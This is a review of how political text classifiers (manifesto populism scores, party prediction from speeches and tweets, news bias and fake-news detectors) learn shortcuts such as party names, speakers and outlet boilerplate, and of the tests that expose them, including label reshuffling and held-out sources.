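The Austrian data contained a larger mistake, which amounted to an unplanned experiment. Only 4 of the 27 manifestos were labelled with the right party and year. The five labelled as the populist Freedom Party's were by the Social Democrats or the People's Party, neither of which is on the populist list. Four of the five came from parties in government at the time, and Jankowski and Huber found little populist language when they read them.

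The Freedom Party still received high populism scores, although the forest was not trained on any of its manifestos under its own name. Freedom Party manifestos labelled as those of non-populist parties scored low. The most important stem in the Austrian model was "ovp", the abbreviation for the People's Party, and its presence made the model more likely to classify a sentence as populist.

Austria's area under the curve of 0.77 was close to the 0.80 for France and 0.81 for the Netherlands, so the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. The apparent decline in the People's Party's populism was also an artefact, since only one of the five manifestos in that series was its own. Of the others, two were by the Social Democrats, one by the Greens and one by Team Stronach, a populist party.

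### The reshuffling test

Jankowski and Huber then deliberately reproduced the Austrian mistake in all six countries. They randomly reassigned the party-and-year labels among each country's manifestos, reran the whole procedure and recorded the scores. They did this 500 times per country, or 100 times for the Netherlands and Spain, where the collections are large. They replaced the random forest with logistic regression because it runs much faster, and the two had performed similarly in the original article.

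The test measures how much the label alone contributes by keeping each manifesto's text the same while sometimes giving it a populist party's label and sometimes another party's.

| Country | Rise in a manifesto's average score when it had a populist label | Did the original scores match POPPA better than reshuffled ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.24 to 0.29 | Not significantly |
| France | 0.19 to 0.25 | Yes |
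| Germany | 0.16 to 0.22 | Not significantly |
| Italy | 0.24 to 0.33 | Not significantly |
| Netherlands | 0.08 to 0.21 | Yes |
| Spain | 0.16 to 0.31 | Not significantly |

Scores built on random manifesto content correlated with experts' ratings of the parties, although the two should have no systematic relationship. Within countries, the average correlation was 0.69 with POPPA and 0.56 with V-Party.

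The random split explains how this can happen. Suppose the label "AfD 2017" is randomly assigned to a Green manifesto. The classifier trains on 70% of that manifesto's sentences, all marked populist, and learns some of its vocabulary, so it classifies many of the remaining 30% as populist too. The AfD receives the resulting high score, and experts do rate it as very populist. If the researchers had instead held out whole manifestos, the classifier could have learned nothing about the test texts from random labels, and the correlation should have been close to zero.

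A modest rise in scores is enough to produce a high correlation. If a share q of parties is on the populist list, their average score is higher by g, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between score and label is

r = g√(q(1 − q)) / √(g²q(1 − q) + σ²)

If one party in five is on the list and the gap is 0.2, r is 0.62 when σ is 0.10 and 0.85 when σ is 0.05. Averaging a party's scores over several elections reduces σ. Jankowski and Huber averaged the scores by party for the comparison with POPPA but used individual manifestos for the one with V-Party, which is probably one reason why the correlation was higher with POPPA.

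In the reshuffling test, the method passes the validation check even when given the wrong texts, so a correlation of 0.84 with POPPA cannot show that the classifier detected populism. The original scores may still contain information about populism, which the feature analysis and comparisons with hand-coded text can help test.

The correct manifestos gave clearly better agreement than random ones only in France and the Netherlands. Jankowski and Huber attribute this to the models separating the two groups of parties more easily when the texts were correctly assigned, not to their detecting populism. This is reasonable, because with correct labels all of a party's manifestos fall in the same group, and its name and favourite phrases always indicate that group. Reshuffling spreads the manifestos across both groups, so a classifier that only recognised parties would also do better with the correct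 labels. However, that advantage should exist in every country, and it is unclear why it was substantial in only two.

### The correction and what it answers

Jankowski and Huber had reported the data errors to Di Cocco and Monechi before publishing their critique. In January 2022, Di Cocco and Monechi (2022) issued a corrigendum and addendum to their article. They explained that the Austrian labels were left over from their unpublished reshuffling analysis and acknowledged the duplicate German manifesto. With corrected data and gradient boosting, the correlation with POPPA was 0.82.

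They also conceded the central point about validation, that their way of labelling can produce spurious correlations with expert surveys even when the manifestos are mislabelled. But they disputed the size of the effect. When they reshuffled the labels 100 times themselves, the positive correlations that remained were always considerably lower than the correlation with the correct labels. They concluded that the content of the manifestos does affect the result.

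The two findings can be reconciled because Jankowski and Huber calculated their correlations within each country, whereas Di Cocco and Monechi pooled parties from several countries. When Jankowski and Huber pooled the countries, they also found that the original scores did better than reshuffled ones.

The addendum rebuts the strongest form of the claim that manifesto content is irrelevant. It does not show that the relevant content is populism, because correct labels also make party names and policy vocabulary more useful to the classifier. It also does not validate the changes over time.

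The best evidence for the proxy is still the Italian hand coding, which Jankowski and Huber chose not to discuss because the article advocates the cheaper proxy. In the addendum, reshuffled scores agreed less well with the hand-coded scores than correctly labelled ones did. This comparison is more informative than one with another expert survey because the hand-coded scores come from content labels. But it covers only one country and compares parties. If the hand-coded populist sentences are concentrated in the parties on the list, a classifier that only recognised parties would rank them in much the same order. Di Cocco and Monechi also found that the two classifiers relied on somewhat different words. The classifier trained on hand-coded sentences used stems such as "state", "citizen" and "pay". The other also used ambiguous stems, such as that of a verb meaning "must", which they thought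 probably reflected the parties' style.

Separate work suggests that populist content alone would not produce such close agreement with the PopuList. *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* (2023) scored manifesto sentences directly for populism and averaged the results by party. Parties on the PopuList scored higher, but the averages only weakly predicted whether a party was listed, with an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The sentence classifier may have been inaccurate, or manifestos may contain little populist rhetoric. In either case, a manifesto-based score that separates the parties much better probably draws on something other than populist content.

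Di Cocco's later writing concentrates on the weaknesses of hand-coding. In *Measuring Populism*, Di Cocco (April 2022) described asking Twitter followers to classify one sentence from a speech by the Italian right-wing politician Francesco Storace, which mentioned national sovereignty and the profits banks make from issuing money. Of the 46 people who answered, 72% called it non-populist, 15% called it populist and 13% did not know. Several said they needed more context. In *Supervised machine learning to study political communication*, Di Cocco (2023) argued that hand-coded training data can embed the coders' biases, so that results vary considerably with who did the coding.

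These are real drawbacks of content labels, but the objection to inherited labels still applies. Although readers disagree about Storace's sentence, "afd" or a Catalan article is still not a sign of populism.

Jankowski and Huber do not reject machine learning for measuring populism, but they attribute many of the problems to the decision not to code it by sentence or paragraph. They point to a 2022 study in which Dai and Kustov trained classifiers on hand-coded paragraphs. Other classifiers trained on hand-labelled text, such as *PopBERT* (2023) for the German parliament, follow the same approach. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) instead gives language models the rules written for human coders and tests them on twelve speeches.

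## Speeches and posts labelled by the politician's party

A manifesto represents a whole party, whereas a speech or post comes from one politician. Politicians rarely change party, so a classifier trained on party labels can predict the label by recognising either the party or the politician, for example from an MP's favourite phrases.

Whether a party is in government also affects how its members talk, whatever their ideology, because governing parties defend policies and opposition parties attack them. Parties' regional bases affect what they talk about. In Finland, for example, the Centre Party often discusses farming, peat and particular municipalities. If a party supplies more text in some years than in others, the issues of the day also hint at the party. It is less clear whether topic counts as a shortcut, since a party's choice of subjects is partly ideological. But a speech about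 taxes may argue for raising or cutting them, so a classifier can recognise the topic without recognising the position.

### Early tests in Washington and Ottawa

The early studies used classifiers based on word counts, mainly support-vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes. *Classifying Party Affiliation from Political Speech* (Yu, Kaufmann and Diermeier, 2008) tested whether such classifiers depend on particular people and periods. Classifiers trained on speeches from the US House of Representatives in 2005 also worked on Senate speeches from that year, but the reverse was not true. The Senate has 100 members and the House 435, so a Senate classifier may have relied more on individual speakers, though differences between the chambers' debates could also explain the result. The House classifiers did better on recent Senate speeches than on older ones.

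*Read My Lips* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2018) tested four methods on Senate speeches from 1995 to 2014. Accuracy fell on sessions of Congress four or more years from the training session, but two of the methods did slightly better on neighbouring sessions than on the session they were trained on. Sapiro-Gheiler attributes these higher scores to senators who appeared in both the training and test data. The same-session test excluded senators used in training, but many of them also sat in the next session.

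Training and test sets can share many of the same politicians. Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010), in *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech*, point to an earlier Senate study by Diermeier and colleagues that reported up to 94% accuracy. Of the 50 senators in its test set, 44 were also in the training data.

Hirst and colleagues examined the government or opposition role in the Canadian House of Commons. They combined everything an MP said into one document, so that within a parliament no speaker appeared in both training and test data, and trained support-vector machines to separate liberals from conservatives. The Liberals governed in the 1997–2000 parliament and the Conservatives in the 2006–2008 one, so the researchers could also train on one parliament and test on the other with the roles reversed. These are the results for the English text:

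| Training data | Test data | Question period | Debates | Always choosing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 1997–2000 | 96.9% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| 2006–2008 | 2006–2008 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 55.8% |
| 1997–2000 | 2006–2008 | 43.3% | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| 2006–2008 | 1997–2000 | 34.5% | 36.2% | 65.5% |

The classifiers failed across parliaments even though some MPs sat in both, which should have helped. Hirst and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned party status, not ideology. The accuracy figures alone do not establish this. A classifier that recognised party status perfectly would have labelled almost every MP wrongly after the change of government. The scores were instead close to 44.2% and 34.5%, which a classifier would get by giving every MP the label of the larger group in its training data, so the classifiers may have found little they could use in the new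 parliament.

Other results point more directly to the party's role in government or opposition. In question period, under both Liberal and Conservative governments, the words "we", "member", "bloc" and "québécois" indicated the governing party, while "prime", as in "prime minister", indicated the opposition. Positive language was also associated with being in government. A classifier using only the amounts of positive and negative emotion in an MP's words reached 80.5% accuracy in the earlier question period, compared with 60.5% for always choosing the larger group.

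Hirst and colleagues also added the left-wing parties to the opposition group. In the 1997–2000 parliament, this put left-wing MPs in the same class as conservatives, which should have made a classifier that relied on ideology less accurate, but accuracy in question period fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. In the later parliament, where the left-wing parties were grouped with the Liberals, accuracy fell more, from 88.3% to 78.2%.

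The group expanded this work in a 2014 book chapter, *Text to ideology or text to party status?* Hirst (2014) wrote in a post about the chapter that the language of attack and defence "may dominate and confound any sensitivity to ideology". The effect probably depends on the institution. Canadian parties have strong discipline, and question period consists largely of hostile questions to ministers. According to a summary of Hirst's research at the University of Toronto, classification relied more on ideology in the European Parliament, which is not divided into government and opposition.

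Later work also finds that role and setting matter. *Government and Opposition in Danish Parliamentary Debates* (Navarretta and Hansen, 2024) confirms that government and opposition speeches differ in Denmark. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their questions in committee hearings, using methods including fine-tuned BERT and random forests. Overall accuracy was 59%, 8 points above always choosing the larger party. Accuracy ranged from almost chance in some committees to over 70% in others. It also varied with whether one party controlled the government.

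### A dataset designed to separate speakers

Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament*, tried to make speaker recognition less useful. Their dataset comes from ParlaMint, a collection of speeches from 29 national and regional parliaments. Each speech inherits a left or right label from Wikipedia's description of the speaker's party, and a second label records whether that party was in government or opposition. The researchers left centrist parties out of the left-right task and applied four rules:

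- They took at most 20 speeches from each speaker, because a few people, such as party leaders, give most of the speeches.
- For the left-right task, they put each speaker in either the training data or the test data, never both. Each parliament's test set has about 2,000 speeches from roughly 100 to 200 speakers.
- For the government-opposition task, they preferred test speakers who also appear in the training data in the opposite role. A classifier that recognises such a speaker will then predict the wrong role.
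- They replaced party names and abbreviations with a placeholder, though some alternative names remained.

The preferred split for the government-opposition task was possible in only three parliaments, those of Austria, Slovenia and Ukraine. It was impossible in Poland, for instance, because one party governed throughout the period. Çöltekin and colleagues also wanted to test on different parties from those in training, but many parliaments have too few parties on one side. The left-right test therefore holds out speakers but not parties, so a classifier can still do well by recognising the phrases and concerns that members of a party share.

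The researchers tested a deliberately simple classifier, logistic regression on short sequences of characters, with no pretrained model. On the left-right task, its macro-F1 ranged from 0.41 in Slovenia to 0.84 in Turkey, where random guessing would give about 0.5. The average across the 28 parliaments was 0.57, both on the test speakers and on random splits of the training data, where the same speaker could appear on both sides of a split. With at most 20 speeches from each person, the model seems to have gained little from recognising individuals. Austria may be an exception, since its score fell from 0.59 on the random splits to 0.52 on the test speakers. Çöltekin and colleagues suggest that this may be because the test set separated speakers better.

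The results on government and opposition are more suggestive of a party shortcut. Scores averaged 0.55 in the three parliaments where the test speakers had changed roles, and 0.77 in Galicia, Hungary and Poland, where no speaker changed roles and recognising the party would often have been enough. A party shortcut would produce this gap, but the six parliaments also differ in other ways. In Ukraine, for example, the opposition gave 69% of the training speeches but only 36% of the test speeches.

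The dataset was built for a shared task, in which teams compete on the same data. The instructions for Touché's *Ideology and Power Identification in Parliamentary Debates 2024* (2024) suggest that teams could use the background information supplied with the speeches to remove the effect of speaker style. Touché's *Multilingual Ideology and Power Identification in Parliamentary Debates* (2025) added a third label, the position of the speaker's party on a four-value scale from populist to pluralist. Like the PopuList labels on manifesto sentences, this label describes the party rather than the speech.

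### What a Finnish classifier noticed and human readers did not

Finnish researchers fine-tuned FinBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on Finnish, to identify a speaker's party from a parliamentary speech. They wanted to know how distinctive the eight main parties sound, so recognising the party was the task rather than a shortcut. Their results still show what a pretrained model learns when its labels are parties.

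The researchers used 252,389 speeches by 605 speakers from 2000 to 2021 and split them randomly, so the same MPs appeared in the training and test data. FinBERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.58 for a support-vector machine. The researchers also asked 438 people to identify the party behind speeches drawn from a set of 100. The readers were right 30% of the time, compared with 62% for the model.

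The researchers used SHAP to find the model's cues. This method hides different groups of words, measures how the prediction changes and estimates how much each word contributed. Many of the cues were political, such as criticism of "bourgeois government" for the Social Democrats and opposition to the European Union for the Finns Party. Readers relied mainly on such topics, but the model also used style.

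The Greens were the clearest case of speaker recognition. One of their MPs, Erkki Pulliainen, gave 4,525 speeches, more than anyone else in the data. When the researchers sampled 20 Green speeches that the model had classified correctly with high confidence, 16 were his. The strongest cues included his characteristic adverbs and adjectives, such as "peculiarly" and "utmost". But speaker recognition does not fully explain the model's results. The number of speeches an MP gave correlated only 0.35 with the model's accuracy on them, and the model classified only 35% of one Centre MP's 1,128 speeches correctly.

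Replacing party names with a placeholder left some clues in the text. Only the Finns Party and the Christian Democrats have plural names in Finnish, so a plural verb after the placeholder narrowed the choice to those two. Some greetings also revealed whether the chair was a man or a woman, which was probably a clue to the date.

All eight parties spent time in both government and opposition during the period, and the researchers expected this to prevent the model from relying on whether a party was in power. This only reduced the problem. The model still used praise for the government as a cue for the National Coalition, which governed for most of the period, and criticism of the government as a cue for the Finns Party.

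### From German speeches to tweets and newspapers

*Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (Schneider, Steuber and colleagues, 2026) labelled each speech in the German Bundestag with the parties that approved of it, so one speech could have several labels. It inferred approval from the official record, which notes which parties applaud, heckle or interrupt. Unlike a plain party label, these labels depend on what the speaker said. But parties usually applaud their own members, so the labels are still likely to correlate strongly with the speaker's party.

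The training speeches date from October 2017 to September 2024. The researchers added 1,751 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an online voting guide for which the parties themselves state whether they agree with each proposal. A language model then rewrote every text in five styles, such as that of a child or a social media post. The combined training set had 570,416 examples. The team fine-tuned 13 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, Llama and Gemma, to predict which of six parties would approve of a text.

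The best model, a German version of DeBERTa, reached an F1 score of 0.84 on data from the same two sources. The article describes an 80:20 split but no rule for keeping all of one speaker's speeches, or all the rewritten versions of one speech, on the same side. If versions of the same speech appeared on both sides, the model could have scored well by recognising the speech.

The transfer tests are more informative. Schneider and colleagues tested whether the three best models could identify the author's party in 535,200 tweets by 597 members of the Bundestag, with an equal number of tweets from each of the six parties. Accuracy was between 50% and 65% on shorter tweets, above 80% on tweets of at least 50 words and as high as 86.4% on those of at least 100. What the models learned from speeches and voting-guide statements therefore carried over to tweets. The test does not rule out that the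 models recognised individual speakers, because the tweets came from members of the two most recent parliaments, many of whom would also have given speeches in the training period.

A test on newspapers avoids that problem. The researchers placed the parties on a left-right scale from −1 to 1, converted the model's outputs to that scale and averaged the scores of each outlet's political articles. Across 33 outlets, the best model's scores differed from the public's ratings by 0.185 on average. Giving every outlet the median rating would have produced an error of about 0.29, so the model had learned something about left and right that did not depend on recognising politicians. The error fell to 0.172 when the researchers adjusted the party positions to fit these same outlets, so the lower figure does not come from an independent test.

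Averages can hide errors on individual texts. One of the models scored Proudhon's slogan "Property is theft" at 0.78, well to the right, although Proudhon was a left-wing anarchist. Whether a party was in government may also have affected the training data. The Left Party and the radical-right AfD were less opposed to each other in the data than the AfD was to the Greens or Social Democrats. Schneider and colleagues suggest this may be because both parties were in opposition and criticised the same governments.

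### A partisan direction inside a language model

In *The Amplifying Mirror* (June 2026), Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without fine-tuning it. The model's internal activations represent text at each layer as lists of 4,096 numbers. Tam trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the author's party from these activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and a tweet's position along it is its partisan score.

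At layer 18, the probe had an area under the curve of 0.945, or 0.935 in five-fold cross-validation. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model represents partisan identity as a direction that researchers can locate and use to steer its output.

Tam does not report keeping each author's tweets on one side of the split. If the same authors appeared on both sides, the probe could have learned to recognise individual members of Congress. A linear probe has enough capacity to do this. Let μₐ be the average activation for author a, and let yₐ be 1 for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat. If the averages are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some set of weights w satisfies

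w · μₐ = yₐ for every author a

A probe can separate the averages of up to 4,096 authors by party, and Congress has only 535 voting members at a time. It could also separate them if a coin toss had divided the authors into two groups. Individual tweets vary around their author's average, so the separation would be imperfect, but a high score on authors in the training data does not by itself show that the probe has found a general partisan direction. Giving each author a random party and retraining the probe would measure how much author recognition contributes to the score, much as Jankowski and Huber's reshuffling did for manifestos. Testing the probe on authors excluded from training would show whether the direction applies to new people.

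A further experiment suggests that the direction does contain political content. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the ten features most useful for predicting party, five responded to recognisable themes such as voting rights or attacks on the administration. For one of them, the 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Republicans. But attacks on an administration also depend on who is in power. The tweets run from September 2016 to February 2023, so training a probe on the Trump years and testing it on the Biden years would help distinguish a politician's party from whether that party is in power.

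Second, Tam pushed the model's activations along the direction while it completed 150 prompts. For "Medicare for All would", a push to the left produced praise for a more equitable system, and a push to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". Such reversals would be surprising if the direction only identified individual authors. But the effect was not consistent. A push to the right on enlarging the Supreme Court produced an argument that a 13-member court would be constitutional. The experiment supports the claim that the direction affects political output, but not the claim that it measures only partisanship. Tam acknowledges that the direction is whatever separates the two parties' tweets, and may not match other ideas of partisanship.

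*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a follow-up, found that formatting affects the score. The same model gave balanced answers to 84 prompts on subjects from abortion to cooking steak, but its activations on those prompts had an average score of 0.169, further towards the Republican end than the average Republican tweet, at 0.080. About two thirds of that score was a constant reflecting the average congressional tweet. Part of the rest came from a set of features, and the largest contributor among them responded to numbered lists, cited statistics and formal wording on all kinds of topics. Of the 20 tweets that activated this feature most, 18 were by Republicans, so the probe had treated formatting as a sign of party.

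## News articles labelled by their outlet

Researchers who train news classifiers often take their labels from organisations that rate whole outlets for political leaning, reliability or propaganda. Outlets are easy to recognise because many of their articles carry the same website notices and editors enforce a house style. But news collections contain dozens of outlets, so researchers can hold several out for testing, which is difficult with a handful of parties.

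### An early warning from propaganda detection

In 2017, Rashkin and colleagues built a classifier that sorted articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Each article inherited its outlet's label, and no class had more than four outlets. The classifier used sequences of one to three words. It scored a macro-F1 of 91 out of 100 on articles from outlets in the training data, but 65 on articles from other outlets.

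Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019), in *Proppy*, suspected that the words revealed an article's topic and outlet. They kept the same kind of classifier, a maximum-entropy model (another name for logistic regression) with no pretrained language model behind it, and varied the description of the text that it received. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for separating propaganda from everything else in Rashkin's collection:

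| Features | Familiar outlets | Unfamiliar outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of one to three words | 90.8 | 50.7 |
| Sequences of three characters | 96.2 | 52.5 |
| NELA, 130 measures such as sentiment and complexity | 82.3 | 64.0 |
| Counts of words from 18 word lists | 68.7 | 61.5 |
| Five measures of vocabulary richness | 55.6 | 54.3 |
| Three readability scores | 40.2 | 45.7 |

A quarter of the articles from unfamiliar outlets were propaganda, so a classifier that gave every article that label would score 40. The two most detailed descriptions did best on familiar outlets and lost about 40 points or more on unfamiliar ones. Vocabulary richness was never very accurate, but it lost almost nothing, probably because it is hard to identify an outlet from five numbers. A researcher who tested only on familiar outlets would have chosen character sequences and missed that NELA worked better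 on unfamiliar ones.

This collection had only two propaganda outlets, so Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues assembled a larger one of 51,294 articles from 104 outlets. Ten of these outlets were propagandistic according to Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets. The researchers trained on half the outlets and tested on the other half. With one propagandistic outlet in the training data, the average F1 was 2.8 for word sequences and 35.0 for character sequences. With five, the scores were 44.8 and 64.5. More outlets helped, although each one also brought more articles. Adding word sequences to all the other features lowered F1 from 65.6 to 53.4.

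The researchers concluded that style matters more than topic for detecting propaganda, and that style features always did better than words. The second claim is too strong, because on Rashkin's original four-way task, word sequences scored 69.2 on unfamiliar outlets and character sequences scored 64.0.

The test articles also inherited their labels from their outlets, so a classifier could still do well by detecting something else that the propagandistic outlets have in common. For example, their articles averaged 1,084 words and punctuation marks, compared with 620 for the other outlets, so length gives some indication of the label.

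### The same test articles, with and without their outlets in training

Comparing familiar with unfamiliar outlets usually means comparing different articles, and one set may simply be harder. Baly and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 1,200 test articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets, for two versions of each model. One version trained on data that included 5,470 other articles from those 12 outlets. The other saw nothing from them. The task was to label each article left, centre or right:

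| Model | Test outlets in training | Test outlets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 41.67% | 41.67% |
| LSTM, an older network that reads words in order | 66.17% | 32.30% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 79.83% | 36.75% |

BERT lost 43 percentage points and did worse than a rule that gives every article the same label. Random guessing among the three labels would be right about 33% of the time. The version without the 12 outlets had about 14% fewer training articles, which probably explains little of the drop.

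The researchers also fine-tuned BERT to predict which of 73 outlets an article came from. It was correct for 80.12% of articles, compared with 10.21% for always predicting the most common outlet. The researchers had deleted the names of authors and outlets from the articles, so BERT must have used other cues. Its macro-F1 was lower, at 59.7, which suggests it performed worse on outlets with few articles.

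Together, the two experiments make a source shortcut the most likely explanation. The outlets are easy to recognise, and the bias classifier stopped working when recognising them no longer helped.

### Scrambling the outlets' labels

Baly and colleagues trained each model once and held out a single set of outlets. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of test with five random divisions of outlets. Each article inherited the label "reliable" or "unreliable" from Media Bias/Fact Check's rating of its outlet. Fine-tuned RoBERTa, given the title and text, scored 96.94% on a random split and an average of 80.36% on held-out outlets, where guessing would give 50%. The held-out scores ranged from below 60% on one division to above 90% on another, so Baly and colleagues' 36.75% might have been considerably different with another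 choice of 12 outlets.

Zhou and colleagues then shuffled the ratings among the outlets, much as Jankowski and Huber had shuffled the labels of party manifestos. After shuffling, an "unreliable" rating was arbitrary, so a classifier could predict it only by learning which outlets had it.

| Model and input | True labels, random split | Shuffled labels, random split | True labels, held-out outlets |
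|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title only | 77.45% | 66.29% | 67.18% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, title only | 85.22% | 74.37% | 70.40% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, title and text | 96.94% | 95.04% | 80.36% |

With the full text, RoBERTa learned the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones. A model could come within two points of 97% accuracy on a random split by memorising outlets, so that score is very weak evidence that it has learned anything about reliability.

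Memorisation is only part of the explanation. When the models saw only titles, the true labels were about 11 points easier to predict than the shuffled ones, so outlets with the same rating must have something in common. The average of 80% on held-out outlets also supports this. The common feature need not be unreliability. The collection labels the Daily Mail unreliable, but the outlet's articles include an accurate report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. Zhou and colleagues note that the report closely resembled same-day coverage by highly rated outlets.

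They also examined why some held-out outlets were easier to classify than others. For each outlet, they divided the distance to the nearest training outlet with the opposite label by the distance to the nearest one with the same label. This ratio was roughly twice as high for the ten outlets the model classified best as for the ten it classified worst. The comparison is partly circular, because the distances came from the classifier's own internal representation, which training had already arranged by label. Still, the result fits the idea that the model does well on outlets that resemble those it was trained on.

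Splitting the articles by date did not expose the shortcut. The researchers tested models trained on articles from 2018 on each month of 2019 and found no clear decline in performance as the gap grew. House style apparently changes too slowly for testing on later articles to substitute for testing on unfamiliar outlets.

### Who labelled the AllSides articles

Baly and colleagues write that AllSides labelled the articles in their collection individually by hand, and report that 3.11% of the articles have a different label from their outlet. Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025) reused the collection in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, but write that each article has the label of its outlet.

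AllSides' descriptions of its ratings mostly support Chun and colleagues. AllSides writes in its *Editorial Philosophy* that it rates "the perspective of sources". Baly and colleagues list independent reviews, third-party analysis and community feedback among the methods behind the article labels, but AllSides presents these as ways of rating outlets. It explains in *How Did We Get That Bias Rating?* that some ratings are preliminary because it often lists interesting articles from sources whose bias it knows little about.

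If the articles do inherit outlet ratings, the 1,080 mismatches need another explanation. According to AllSides' *Media Bias* page, some outlets have separate ratings for news and opinion, so an opinion piece's label could differ from its outlet's main rating. AllSides also revises its ratings, and older articles may have kept earlier ones. Neither explanation is confirmed.

The drop from 79.83% to 36.75% stands either way, because an article's outlet predicts its label about 97% of the time. The doubt matters more for the 3.11% figure, which Baly and colleagues took as evidence that articles generally share their outlet's leaning. If nobody judged the articles individually, that figure does not measure how often articles depart from their outlet's leaning, and most of the collection's labels are inherited.

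Baly and colleagues also predicted articles' labels without using their text. They summarised the profiles of up to 1,000 Twitter followers of each outlet and gave only that summary to a logistic regression. It correctly labelled 62.69% of the articles from held-out outlets, far more than BERT did from the text.

### What gives an outlet away

Chun and colleagues looked for the passages that reveal an outlet. After removing duplicates and articles of unusual length, they had 27,327 articles, with 24 outlets that supplied at least 100 each. They then worked in four steps:

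1. They trained a hierarchical attention network, which combines words into sentences and sentences into an article, to name the outlet. It was right 84% of the time.
2. For each article, they estimated how much each sentence contributed to the prediction. They multiplied the numbers representing the sentence by the corresponding gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each number, and added up the results.
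3. They deleted the sentence with the highest score and repeated the calculation until the network gave the correct outlet a probability below 10%.
4. They grouped each outlet's deleted sentences by similarity, which produced an average of 17.6 groups per outlet.

The groups contained three types of source cue, including complete sentences that recur word for word and templates whose details change. The repeated sentences include "You can unsubscribe at any time" in Politico and text from a New York Times newsletter form where readers must verify that they are not robots. Among the templates, NPR often prints "Update at" followed by a time, and USA Today tends to open with the name of a city.

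The remaining cues were stylistic habits in ordinary sentences. Fox News often uses two dashes, and NPR capitalises prepositions such as "On" and "To". "Mr." is distinctive of both the New York Times and the Washington Times, which have opposite political labels in the collection, so a classifier would need other cues to tell them apart.

A researcher can delete the fixed sentences and templates with a few rules, but Chun and colleagues note that earlier studies did not do this. They consider it impossible to find and remove every stylistic cue.

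### Whether bias classifiers use these cues

Chun and colleagues trained six models to predict political bias. Two were fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which read only the first 512 tokens (words and word fragments) of an article. Two more, called GNN and TE below, combined sentence representations from a frozen RoBERTa. The last two learned to represent words and sentences without a pretrained language model. The random split put 80% of the articles in the training data, so the test data included articles from outlets that also appeared in training.

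They then froze each bias classifier, replaced its output layer and trained only the new layer to name the outlet:

| Model | Accuracy on bias | Accuracy on outlet, after freezing |
|---|---|---|
| HLSTM, no pretrained model | 78% | 54% |
| HAN, no pretrained model | 83% | 60% |
| GNN on frozen RoBERTa sentences | 82% | 55% |
| TE on frozen RoBERTa sentences | 78% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 83% | 73% |
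| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 87% | 78% |

The models' internal representations therefore still contained a good deal of information about the outlet. Even a classifier that judged bias perfectly would contain some of this information, because knowing the bias label narrows 24 outlets down to between 6 and 10. Chun and colleagues infer that the models use outlet information to predict bias, but the test alone cannot establish this, because pretrained models represent many features of a text that a given task does not need. Running the same test on BERT and RoBERTa before they were trained on bias would have shown how much outlet information they already contained.

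Their next experiment is better evidence because it changed the text. They took sentences typical of the three largest outlets for each political label, added each one to the start of 500 test articles with a different label, and checked whether the predicted bias changed. A newsletter notice is unrelated to the politics of the article below it, so a classifier that relied on the content should not change its prediction.

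The inserted sentences changed BERT's prediction 62% of the time on average, RoBERTa's 57% and GNN's 53%. For the other three models, the averages were between 29% and 44%. For each outlet, Chun and colleagues averaged only the most effective half of the fixed sentences and templates and the most effective 5% of the sentences with stylistic cues, which for Politico meant 14 of 280 sentences. The figures therefore show how often well-chosen sentences can mislead a classifier, and the average effect of a source cue must be smaller.

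Politico's fixed sentences and templates changed RoBERTa's prediction 83% of the time, while those from The Hill, a centrist outlet, did so 12% of the time. Chun and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the cues appear, since one of Politico's appears in about 250 articles and one of The Hill's in about 50. But the best stylistic sentences from The Hill changed RoBERTa's prediction 93% of the time and BERT's every time.

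Two features of the design make the size of the effect harder to interpret. The researchers do not report inserting neutral sentences for comparison, so putting any unrelated sentence at the front might have caused some of the changes. The stylistic sentences also came from real news articles, so they may have contained political content as well as dashes and capital letters. The newsletter notices avoid the second problem and had large effects for several outlets, which is good evidence that the models used some source cues, though they may have used other features too.

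Both teams went on to test ways of suppressing outlet information during training, including adversarial training, a triplet loss and a model called RatAA.

### A fake-news collection that needs no reading

The most extreme case is ISOT, a widely used collection that combines 21,417 real articles from the Reuters news agency with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The label "fake" therefore describes where an article came from. Classifiers regularly score above 98% on it. Verma (2026) audited the collection in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, mainly with simple linear classifiers based on words and word pairs.

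Each article has a subject field with values such as "politicsNews" or "left-news". No value occurs in both classes, so a classifier given only this field scored an F1 of 1.000.

Verma then removed two known leaks from the data. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.37% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training data. Before the cleaning, a logistic regression that used only titles and text had an F1 of 0.9935. Removing the duplicates lowered this by 0.70 points, and removing the agency's name lowered it by 0.49. Doing both lowered it by 1.21 points, to 0.9814, so the task was easy even without these leaks.

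Deleting more words did not solve the problem either. Verma ranked single words by their weight in the classifier and removed the strongest ones:

| Words removed | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
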